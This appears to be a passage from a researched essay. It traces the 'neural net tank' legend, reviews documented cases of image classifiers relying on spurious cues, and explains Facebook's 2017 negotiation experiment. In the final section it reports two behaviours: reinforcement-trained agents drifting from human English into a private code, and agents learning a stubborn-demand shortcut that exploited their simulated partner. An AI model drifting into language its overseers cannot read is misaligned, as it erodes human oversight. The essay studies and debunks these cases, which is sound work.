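One filter in the same paper handles contrast better than a plain Laplacian. It compares a pixel with a square frame of pixels around it and marks the pixel as part of an object if it differs from their average by at least twice their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 8. A pixel of 120 differs by 20, which exceeds the threshold of 16. If every value doubles, the difference becomes 40 and the threshold 32, so the filter still marks the pixel. The real filter also required a fixed minimum difference. Engineers who wanted a machine to ignore changes in lighting therefore had at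 least one way to discount contrast as well as brightness.

The second briefing was about CONFLEX, short for "conditioned reflex computer," which the staff thought had developed from the perceptron. A later report in the CIA's files, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), describes tests of equipment built to feed pictures to CONFLEX. The machine had broken down, so the contractor, whose name the censors removed, simulated its learning on ordinary computers. The program adjusted its weights after each mistake until it made none on the training pictures.

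In one set of tests, the system had to distinguish tanks from a background class of natural terrain and other man-made objects. On pictures it had not seen in training, it recognized 88.9% of the tanks but only 61.4% of the backgrounds. The contractor reported an overall score of 84.3%. These three figures are consistent only if about five out of six test pictures contained a tank, so a machine that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%.

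The contractor then turned the tank pictures to four different angles, and the system got 178 of 206 right, with no significant difference between the angles. This showed, as the contractor intended, that the system still worked when a picture was turned. But all 206 pictures contained tanks, so a machine that labeled every picture "tank" would have scored 100%. The test also could not have exposed a shortcut based on average brightness, film grain or the kind of ground around the tank, because turning a picture changes none of these.

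This project is in some ways closer to the tank story than Philco's. It used a machine that learned from its mistakes, and the machine had trouble with new pictures. But its builders never reported perfect results followed by failure. They suspected "over-training," which they attributed to forcing the system to learn very poor examples along with good ones. They also wrote that future work would have to check the effect of the imagery surrounding a target, so they knew the background might matter. The backgrounds they used included snow-covered terrain, and snow alone would have been a useful cue if none of their tanks stood on it.

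### Whether tanks were a minor subject

Researchers in the 1960s would have agreed with Branwen up to a point. In *Transactions of the Symposium on Photo Interpretation*, a speaker from the System Development Corporation said that engineers had tried to make machines screen photographs "to a much more limited extent" than they had tried to make them read print. Tanks were only one possible target, and most of the pictures in the 1966 tests showed civilian objects such as roads and buildings, which the contractor regretted.

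A search for early papers on neural networks would miss much of the work on military photo reading, which was published elsewhere. In *Automatic Photo Reading*, Hawkins and Munsey (1963) described a cheap method for counting simple objects in aerial photographs, which they had developed at another division of Ford, by then Philco's owner. Holmes (1966) wrote *Automatic photointerpretation and target location* at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where the perceptron was developed. When the CIA's photo center justified a new contract in January 1966, it listed four promising systems for recognizing targets. O'Connor quotes the list, which includes MINOS II, a "Tactical Target Recognizer" for the Army, and two others for the Army and Air Force. The center judged that all the systems built so far had "serious deficiencies."

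The Army's interest continued. Its 1970 conference on numerical analysis concentrated on pattern recognition, according to *Introductory Remarks* (Bramley, 1970), and the program included a paper on extracting features from digitized photographs of tanks.

Branwen is therefore probably right that tanks were a minor subject in neural network research overall, but they were an ordinary target in military photo reading. Several groups had the money and equipment to train a machine on them. None of these records describes a machine that learned the weather, but they show that the lack of well-known rivals to Philco is poor evidence that it had none.

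### Whether Philco is the source

One detail in Nilsson's notes strengthens the case for Philco. Kanal and Randall gave a paper, "Target Detection in Aerial Photography," at WESCON, an electronics convention held in Los Angeles in August 1964. That fits the place and rough date Edward Fredkin gave for the talk where he asked about brightness. Branwen had guessed a slightly earlier date from another 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall, "Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis."

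Philco's engineers were already writing about the Laplacian, an edge filter, in 1962. If Fredkin asked his question at WESCON, he asked it too late to have prompted Philco to start filtering for edges, which Branwen suggests it might have done. The engineers would already have at least partly anticipated his objection, which makes it less likely that the flaw he suspected was real.

Fredkin's "random net" fits Philco less well, since Philco's engineers chose the layout of their blocks. The perceptron had partly random connections between its inputs and its first layer, though according to one of the papers in the CIA's file, talk of randomness had come to obscure how the machine worked. Albert Murray of Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had presented a paper on using perceptrons to interpret photographs in 1961, and SRI described MINOS II at WESCON the year before Kanal and Randall's talk.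 Fredkin might have used "random net" loosely for any machine of this kind, or he might have been listening to someone other than Kanal and Randall.

Branwen's account also relies too much on secrecy. The Army classified the final reports, which may have kept Philco's engineers from answering a rumor with their best results, but they could still publish other work. "System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening", by Harley, Kanal and Randall, appeared in 1968, and Agrawala (1977) reprinted it in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. If people in the field were already saying that the Philco machine had only measured brightness, the engineers could have replied in print. They may not have heard the rumor, or it may not have existed yet.

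Philco's project remains the best candidate for the experiment that inspired the story, because it is the only known one that combines tanks, the right number of pictures, a perfect held-out test and a talk in Los Angeles at about the right time. It is not a candidate for an actual case of the failure described in the story.

### The records that could settle it

A list of Philco's 200 patches, with the frame, date and time of each, would be the most useful document. If patches with and without tanks came from the same frames, the machine could not have succeeded by recognizing the weather. If they came from different flights, it would be reasonable to suspect that it did. Someone with the original film, the scanner's circuit diagrams and the cutoff that turned filtered values into 1s and 0s could then rebuild the machine and test it on tanks in dull light and empty ground in bright light.

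The final reports that the Army classified could show whether anyone tried the machine on new film, and what happened. If a test failed, they are the most likely place to find a record of it. Searchers could start with the Army contract number that Nilsson gives, DA-36-039-SC-90742, and the March 1963 Philco reports he cites. Harley said that Philco had since "vanished into thin air" through a series of sales, so the files of the sponsor, the Army's Electronics Research and Development Laboratory, are a better prospect than the company's.

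These documents might show that the Philco machine did not fail in the way the story describes, but they might not show where the story came from. The most useful evidence of its origin would be an attendance list from the 1964 session in Los Angeles, notes of the discussion, or a letter from the 1960s or 1970s repeating Fredkin's objection as a fact. A report of a similar failure at SRI, Cornell or one of the other contractors would make Philco a less likely source. Such a report could still turn up, since the CIA's files on the perceptron stayed secret for some forty years.

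## Experiments and documented cases of classifiers using the wrong cue

Philco's reports are missing, but other evidence shows that classifiers can make the mistake in the tank story. Researchers have produced it on purpose, and several have found it in systems they thought were working.

### How a wrong cue passes a held-out test

Suppose a photographer takes 100 pictures of tanks and 100 of empty forest, and 90 of the tank pictures but only 10 of the forest pictures happen to be sunny. A rule that measures only brightness labels every sunny picture "tank" and every cloudy one "no tank".

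| Photos | Sunny tanks | Cloudy tanks | Sunny forest | Cloudy forest | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shoot | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Weather balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Weather reversed | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 20 of 200 (10%) |

If the researchers hold out a random half of the original photos for testing, about 90% of the tanks in that half will also be in sunshine, and the rule will score about 90% again.

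The worse of two systems can also score higher on the test. A program that detects tanks and is right 85% of the time in any weather would score 5 points lower than the brightness rule on the held-out photos, but 35 points higher once the weather was balanced.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. They used a well-known collection of newsgroup posts in which headers and authors' names often revealed the correct label. They then deleted many of those clues by hand and trained a second version. On held-out posts, the original scored 94.0% and the cleaned version 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects, half on each, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. Anyone who chose by the held-out score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the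 web pages. Many researchers had already published classifiers for this task without noticing the flaw in the data.

A careful researcher who suspected the weather could catch the brightness rule without taking new photos. The rule misclassifies all 20 of the original 200 photos that break the pattern, so scoring those cloudy tanks and sunny forests separately would expose it. The usual tank story has no such exceptions, so no test on its photos alone could distinguish a tank detector from a weather detector.

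Geirhos and colleagues list "tank legend" among the names researchers have used for shortcut learning. They also propose a rule, adapted from the study of animal behavior, that researchers should never credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance.

### The snow detector

One of the best-known examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues made it bad on purpose to find out whether people could spot a bad classifier.

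The researchers picked 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They ran the photos through an early stage of Google's Inception network, which others had already trained, and fitted a simple statistical model to the output rather than training a neural network on the photos. Early stages mostly detect edges, colors and textures, so the model had little chance of learning the shape of a wolf. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

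The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they would trust the classifier in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. The students next saw the same photos along with the regions that had most influenced each answer. After that, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

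The students saw the photos twice and there was no comparison group, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The experiment also tested people, and it doesn't show how often a classifier trained on ordinary photos would make this mistake, since the researchers had left their own classifier almost nothing else to learn.

Retellings soon left out that the wolf and husky classifier was flawed on purpose. In June 2017 the writer Evgeniy Nikolaychuk described a neural network that had "learned" to tell dogs from wolves by looking at grass and snow, as if its makers had not intended this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares his version with the original paper and concludes that he misremembered it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also lists the wolf and husky example alongside accidental failures.

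This gives some support to Gwern Branwen's account of the tank story, in which Edward Fredkin's question about brightness turned into a report of a real failure. Both the source and the retelling of the wolf story survive, and the retelling turned a demonstration into an accident in less than a year and a half, while the tank story had about thirty years to change.

### Bubbles, boats and copyright tags

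The closest documented match to the tank story is a classifier for 54 classes of insects that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose account Branwen quotes, was working on. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, stored in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed one box at a time, so each class had its own session, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well. Then a saliency map, an image that marks which pixels most affect the output, showed that it was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects.

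Dietterich gives no accuracy figures and describes no follow-up test with the bubbles removed. But the account is first-hand, unlike the tank story, and Dietterich had no reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. Dietterich already knew that story, and called the error "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)." Dietterich recommends photographing specimens in random order, even when nobody knows what might otherwise go wrong.

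Branwen's list of real cases also includes a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs. One entrant, Gidi Shperber, started from a network already trained on a large general collection of images. It solved the problem almost at once, but then failed on the competition's own validation photos. Each boat tended to catch certain fish, so the network could predict the fish from the boat in the picture.

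Researchers often call such failures the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early-1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been responding to the questioner's posture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) identifies the cue as facial expressions and treats "Clever Hans" behavior in machine learning as another name for using shortcuts. The accounts differ slightly, but unlike the tank story, this one has an investigator who separated the cue from the right answer and recorded what happened.

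Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did the same with pictures of horses. They studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. They calculated how much each pixel had contributed to each answer and drew the result as a heat map. For certain horse pictures, one classifier's heat maps were brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag giving the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the PASCAL challenge's organizers and participants had overlooked the tags for many years.

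Heat maps can mislead, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifier on edited pictures. Its score for "horse" fell sharply when they cut the tag out of a horse picture, and its output changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

The classifier that relied on the tags used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarizes small patches of an image statistically, although people often cite this case as a failure of neural networks. The neural network in the study relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected it. It used a different shortcut for airplanes, which it recognized by the plain blue padding the researchers had added at the borders to make the pictures square.

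The horse case has also been exaggerated in retelling. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* says that copyright tags let the classifier identify horses "almost perfectly." Only a fifth of the horse pictures had tags, so a classifier that relied on them alone would have missed about four horses in five. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier also used the horse and rider, and the wooden hurdles common in show-jumping pictures.

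### Chest X-rays

Medical imaging has produced better evidence, because researchers can test a network on patients from another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

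A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the held-out images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone, both well below its score on the combined set.

The mixture was easier to classify because the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861.

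Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

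Geirhos and colleagues merge these two networks when they describe a pneumonia classifier that had "unexpectedly learned" to identify hospitals almost perfectly. The original researchers had trained a separate network to identify hospitals. Its success shows that the cue was available to the pneumonia network but doesn't show that the pneumonia network used it.

Another experiment does show that. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had a 5% overall rate of pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of the cases came from each hospital. They trained a network on each group and tested it on held-out images from the same two hospitals and on images from Indiana.

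| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score at the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the network performed about equally well everywhere. As the hospital became more predictive, the network's score on held-out images rose, and the gap between that score and its score on the Indiana images widened. The tank story lacks a comparable test, which would vary the share of tanks photographed in sunshine and measure how the results changed. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection contained only 39 images with pneumonia, but the rise in the held-out scores is clear.

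The same study found a difference in image tones similar to the difference in brightness in the tank story. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the inpatient wards, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with the tones inverted, so that air looked white. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%). A network trained to tell the two departments' images apart made no mistakes on 6,254 images. The researchers noticed the inversion only when they inspected the images by eye. They did not test whether their pneumonia network relied on it, and the emergency images also carried distinctive text.

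In 2019, Badgeley, Zech and other colleagues reported a related problem in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*.

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce early in the pandemic, so several research teams took them from one source, such as figures in scientific papers, and took X-rays of other patients from another. A network trained on such data could learn to recognize the source instead of the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on two collections. The first was assembled this way, combining 408 COVID images gathered online with 112,120 other images from the NIH. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, and they expected it to be less prone to the problem.

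DeGrave and colleagues' networks scored 0.995 and 0.992 on held-out images from the collections they were trained on. On images from the other collection, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.76, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Using simpler models did not help, and neither did relabeling the Spanish images so that only those with visible signs of COVID counted as positive.

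Saliency maps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. To test the effect of the markers, the researchers swapped them between a COVID image and a negative one. The swap raised the network's estimated odds of COVID in the negative image from about one in a million to about even. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect. The network still classified the COVID image as positive after the swap, but the odds dropped from about 22,000 to 1 to about 80 to 1, so the marker was one cue among several.

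A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut if the cue works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex in X-rays from either collection. If men had COVID more often than women in both, a network could use sex as a cue and keep part of its score without detecting any disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network might learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could do well at every hospital and still be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis have no tube yet.

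It is not always obvious which cues are wrong. Some skin cancer classifiers give a higher risk when a photo contains a ruler or a doctor's purple ink. Branwen argues that this may be a sensible use of evidence, because doctors measure and mark the spots that worry them. Using these cues is reasonable if the classifier gives a second opinion on doctors' photos, but it would not help someone photographing a mole at home.

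### Whether the tank failure could happen now

In 2017 Branwen argued that several routine practices made a network trained with the methods of the time unlikely to fail exactly as in the tank story, by measuring only overall brightness.

The first is preprocessing. Many programs standardize each picture by subtracting its average brightness and dividing by the spread of its pixel values, which removes differences in contrast that Philco's edge filter could have left in. But many others subtract one average computed over the whole training set, which leaves sunny pictures brighter than cloudy ones.

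Developers also alter the training pictures at random, for example by brightening or darkening them. Suppose the sunny photos have an average brightness of 140 and the cloudy ones 100, and the program shifts each photo randomly by up to 60 in either direction. The sunny photos now range from 80 to 200 and the cloudy ones from 40 to 160. The best possible brightness rule is now right about two-thirds of the time instead of always, so training can reduce errors further by using other cues. Shadows, the cue in the Dreyfus brothers' version, would survive this change, as they would an edge filter.

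Branwen's argument from pretraining is stronger. Developers seldom train an image network from scratch on a few hundred photos. They usually start with one that has already learned to sort a million varied pictures into a thousand categories, then adjust it for the new task. Such a network already responds to edges and shapes, and a single simple cue would not have worked across so many categories.

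Finally, Branwen expects developers to notice if a network is detecting brightness instead of tanks. Its heat map would look like noise rather than outline a tank. An army would also want to know where the tank was in the picture, and a brightness detector could not show that.

Branwen cites a demonstration by Henderson and Rothe (2017) of *Picasso*, their program for inspecting image classifiers. They quote the tank story and ask whether the program could have helped the Army's researchers. They gave VGG16, a widely used pretrained network, a photo of tanks from the First World War. The network still classified the picture as a tank when they covered parts of the sky, but it became much less certain when they covered parts of the treads.

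The demonstration used one photo and one network, which had not been trained on tanks in one kind of weather and empty forest in another. It shows what the result looks like when a network works properly. To test Branwen's prediction, Henderson and Rothe would have had to retrain VGG16 on biased photos and then cover the sky. Even that might have missed a rule based on average brightness, since covering one small patch barely changes the average of the whole picture.

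The medical cases are a good answer to the argument from pretraining. Zech and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues, and Shperber, in the fish case, all started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, the collection of a million pictures that Branwen has in mind. Pretraining may make a network less likely to rely on average brightness, but it also helps it recognize a metal token, a printed letter or a boat.

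Heat maps have a mixed record. They revealed that classifiers were relying on the bubbles in Dietterich's images and the tags on the horse photos. But Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the heat maps for all 20 of their categories by eye without noticing the airplane shortcut. They found it only when a program sorted the maps into groups. Two of the six COVID papers whose training data DeGrave and colleagues single out have "explainable" in their titles.

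So Branwen is probably right about brightness alone and too optimistic about shortcuts in general. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that dataset bias does not seem to be a particularly serious or common problem in practice, since otherwise people could name many deployed systems that it had made useless. One piece of evidence for this is Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), in which a car detector's performance fell from 57% to 36% when it was moved from one collection of photos to another, but the detector still worked.

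The X-ray results fit that pattern. All of the networks still did better than chance at a new hospital, and those that Zech and colleagues trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the hospital where they were trained. But a medical detector doesn't have to be useless to be a problem. If it is only somewhat worse than its makers believe, it may stay in use, whereas one that fails completely, like the one in the tank story, gets sent back.

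It is hard to establish how often that happens. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the systems whose training data DeGrave and colleagues criticized, but it is unclear whether doctors used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such systems was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals feared lawsuits. This supports Branwen's view that few badly biased systems reach the real world, though here the reason was hospitals' caution rather than better training.

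Branwen also expects the problem to correct itself, because each mistake a system makes in use becomes a new training example. That works only if someone finds out the right answer and reports it to the developers. Joseph Janizek, one of DeGrave's coauthors, told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that existing techniques for reducing associations with the wrong cue do not work when the data source and the diagnosis match perfectly, as the weather and the tanks do in the usual story.

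Most of these experiments used networks from 2020 or earlier, each trained to sort images into a few fixed categories. In 2026, someone who wanted to find tanks could use a general model that already recognizes them instead of training one on 200 Army photos, which would avoid the original mistake. But the general model's own training data could still contain accidental cues. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that wrong-cue effects are widespread in models trained without labels, which developers use as the base for many other systems. A system built on such a model can rely on the same wrong cue even if its developer never collected any biased photos.

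The 2026 fake news experiment described earlier supports the same conclusion for text, since the larger language model's performance fell more than the simple one's when the topics changed. It does not give a rate for image models or for multimodal models, which handle both pictures and text. Measuring that would require an experiment like Zech's on a current model, retraining it on tank photos with different shares of sunshine and then testing it with the weather balanced.

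## What Facebook's 2017 negotiation experiment did

The experiment behind the Facebook shutdown story is much easier to check than the one behind the tank story, because the researchers published a paper, their data and their code. Lewis and colleagues wanted to build a program that could bargain with people in ordinary English. Language drift was a side problem, which they mention briefly along with how they avoided it. The exchange between Bob and Alice that newspapers later printed is not in the paper.

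### The bargaining game

Two players see the same collection of five to seven books, hats and balls and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth to them. The researchers generated these values at random, but the whole collection is always worth 10 to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10.

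The players exchange written messages until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the two entries differ, both players score zero. They can also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

In one published game, a person played against the researchers' most elaborate program:

| Items | Value to the program | Value to the person | Who got them |
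|---|---|---|---|
| 4 books | 0 each | 1 each | Person |
| 2 hats | 5 each | 2 each | Program |
| 1 ball | 0 | 2 | Person |

The program scored 2 × 5 = 10 and the person scored (4 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 6. No other division would have given them more than 16 points in total. If the person had held out for one of the hats and got it, the program would have scored 5 and the person 8.

To get examples of real bargaining, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers earned 15 cents per conversation, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. Of the 5,808 conversations they produced, 80.1% ended in agreement, and the workers scored an average of 6.0 points. The researchers set aside 252 scenarios for testing.

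### Imitation, reinforcement and planning

Lewis and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the workers. It read a player's values and the conversation so far, predicted the next word a person would write, and at the end predicted the agreed division. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. In an example from *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk, one side announces that it will take everything and the other replies, "Sounds good to me!"

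The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make the imitation agent bargain harder. One copy of the network practiced against another over 4,086 simulated conversations, and its weights changed according to the points it won. They call this self-play, although in the published version only one copy learned.

The third method, planning, did not change the weights. To choose a message, the program generated ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the highest average score. The researchers tried planning with both the imitation agent and the reinforcement-trained agent.

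### Why the language drifted

In reinforcement learning, the agent gets a single score at the end of a conversation, and the training procedure has to convert it into an adjustment for each word. For the word at position *t*, the paper's formula contains the term

γᵀ⁻ᵗ × (*r* − μ)

Here *r* is the agent's score from the deal, μ is its average score so far, *T* is the length of the conversation, and γ is a discount factor, which the researchers set to 0.95. The full formula sums these terms over all the words the agent wrote. The procedure measures how far the deal's score was above the agent's average and gives the most credit to the words nearest the end.

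Suppose the average is 6 and the agent wins 10 points. The last word gets a credit of 4, and a word 20 places earlier gets 0.95²⁰ × 4, or about 1.4. All of the agent's words become more likely in similar situations. If the agent wins only 3 points, the credits are negative and the words become less likely.

The formula has no term for grammar, clarity or resemblance to human writing. Writing in English affects the score only if it helps the agent get a deal, which depends on the partner.

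An agent chooses its words partly at random, so it sometimes repeats a word or leaves one out. If the conversation ends well, training rewards the mistake along with the agent's other words. This usually does little harm, because a partner that learned from human conversations tends to misunderstand garbled messages. Suppose the agent asks for the hats in plain English and gets a deal worth 8 points nine times out of ten, and no points otherwise, for an average of 7.2. If a garbled request works only four times out of ten, it averages 3.2, and training will discourage it.

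A partner that is also learning can adapt to the garbled request. The network uses the same weights to read and write, so an update that makes the partner more likely to write an odd phrase also changes how it reads that phrase. If the garbled request comes to work nine times out of ten, it also averages 7.2 points, and the formula no longer favors English. Each agent can then adapt to the other's new odd phrases, and the pair can move further from the language they started with.

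Lewis and colleagues report that updating both agents "led to divergence from human language," and they made two changes to prevent it. They froze one agent, so it kept interpreting messages as it had learned to from human conversations. They also made one supervised update after every four reinforcement updates, training the other agent to imitate a small batch of human conversations. Lewis later told Snopes that the team had used established techniques to reward the agents for using English correctly. In the published method, though, the reward depends only on the deal, and neither change alters it.

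Facebook said the agents had their own language before newspapers did. When it announced the research on June 14, 2017, it explained that the researchers had frozen one agent because, when both were learning, they "developed their own language for negotiating." The paper's phrase, "divergence from human language," is a weaker claim. Messages can diverge from English because they have acquired new meanings, or because they have lost their old ones and nothing in the training has restored them. Drift does not have to produce a useful code. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used a different game, models with too weak a tie to English began to produce random words and stopped improving.

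### Results after the changes

The researchers tested four versions of the program against the imitation agent and against people, who believed they were bargaining with other people. Failed negotiations count as zero in the scores.

| Version | Score against the imitation agent | Agreement | Score against people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
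| Reinforcement | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the agent's results against the imitation agent. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2, while two imitation agents playing each other scored about equally.

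The researchers used perplexity to measure how far the agent had moved from human language. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the words people actually wrote. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On the held-out test, perplexity was 5.47 for the imitation agent and 5.86 for the reinforcement-trained agent, so the typical probability given to a person's next word fell from about 18% to about 17%.

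This change is small and may not reflect worse English, because a tougher negotiator will also choose different things to say, as the paper points out. When the researchers had each model rank 2,083 human messages by how likely they were, the messages people had actually sent ranked slightly higher with the reinforcement-trained agent than with the imitation agent. Both measures test how well a model predicts human writing, not how natural its own messages sound. Better evidence of naturalness comes from the agents' negotiations with people, few of whom seemed to realize they were talking to a machine, so the agents in the published tests were not talking like Bob and Alice.

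The results against people are less impressive than the paper suggests. It reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperformed imitation agents in negotiations with humans for the first time. But with failed negotiations included, the two reinforcement-trained versions averaged 4.3 and 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitation agent's 4.7. They did better only when counting just completed deals or comparing each agent's score with its partner's. Only the version that added planning without reinforcement learning beat the imitation agent's average.

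The reinforcement-trained agents had practiced against the imitation agent, which often gave in when they repeated a demand. In a sense they had learned a shortcut, because this tactic was much less effective on people, who were more likely to walk away from a stubborn opponent even though doing so earned them nothing. One of Lewis's slides shows a program sending "I will take the balls and hat" four times while its partner asks whether it is reading the messages.

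Later work with newer models suggests that this kind of training doesn't have to lead to bad English or fewer deals. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of messages with firm language, such as "final offer," from 2% to 43% in a job-interview exercise, but the agents generally remained courteous. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* (2024) used the Facebook game and found that self-play increased the rate of agreement with people.

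### Where the Bob and Alice transcript came from

Adrienne LaFrance published the full transcript in The Atlantic on June 20, 2017, in an article that Nextgov reprinted as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). The Indian fact-checking site BOOM credits a Fast Company article of July 14 with the version that many other outlets picked up. The names "Alice" and "Bob" are just labels that the released code, Facebook AI Research's *end-to-end-negotiator*, uses for the two sides of any simulated negotiation.

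The order of Lewis's slides is the best evidence of which training run produced the transcript. One slide describes self-play with a reward for the deal. The next shows the first half of the transcript, and another shows two agents refusing each other's offers in good English. The two ways of keeping the language human, freezing one model and adding supervised updates, first appear on a later slide. Lewis also told Snopes that in "some initial experiments" the team had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal.

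The transcript therefore probably comes from an early run in which both agents were learning and neither received supervised updates. This is an inference, since no published log identifies the run or gives its settings. No published copy shows which items Bob and Alice were dividing, what the items were worth to them, or whether they reached a deal.

### Whether the repetitions were numbers

Many people have read the repeated words as quantities. This reading seems to come from Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, who told Fast Company that agents drift away from understandable language and invent code words. He gave the example of saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. As Snopes quotes him, Batra was using an analogy to explain how such a code might work, not translating anything Bob or Alice wrote.

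Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* applied the idea to the transcript, explaining one of Bob's messages as a way of saying "I'll have three and you have everything else." It attributed this kind of interpretation to "the researchers" without naming any or citing a test. The article had appeared by July 28, when EEJournal (2017) ran a summary under the same headline. Digital Journal's translation of the line is the earliest clear example among the surviving reports discussed here, though it may not have been the first. In 2026 Kahn stated almost the same translation as fact.

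Nobody appears to have published a test of this reading. The transcript is too short to settle it but allows a rough check. The table omits the rows of periods at the end of Bob's messages.

| Bob's message | Total number of "i"s | "i"s just before "everything else" |
|---|---|---|
| i can i i everything else | 3 | 2 |
| you i everything else | 1 | 1 |
| i i can i i i everything else | 5 | 3 |
| i | 1 | — |
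| you i i i i i everything else | 5 | 5 |
| you i i i everything else | 3 | 3 |

The third message supposedly means "I'll have three." It contains five "i"s, so the translation works only if the two before "can" do not count. That could be the rule, but nothing else in the transcript supports it. It is also unclear what Bob would be asking for three of, since none of these messages names an item.

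Alice's messages fit the theory worse. In the Atlantic's copy, the first one repeats "to me" eight times, but the game never had more than seven items, so the repetitions cannot be a simple count of what Alice wanted. The copies also disagree on how often the phrase appears. The first message ends with a stray "to" in the Atlantic's version and with "me" on Lewis's slide. Alice's replies don't obviously track Bob's numbers either. Bob twice wrote three "i"s before "everything else", and Alice replied with "a ball" the first time and "zero" the second.

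Some retellings also describe the code as efficient. Kahn writes that it "conveyed meaning efficiently," and Digital Journal called it a more efficient solution than English. Alice's first message is about 20 words long, while the people in the researchers' data averaged 7.6 words per turn. The agents had no incentive to be brief because the reward formula did not penalize extra words.

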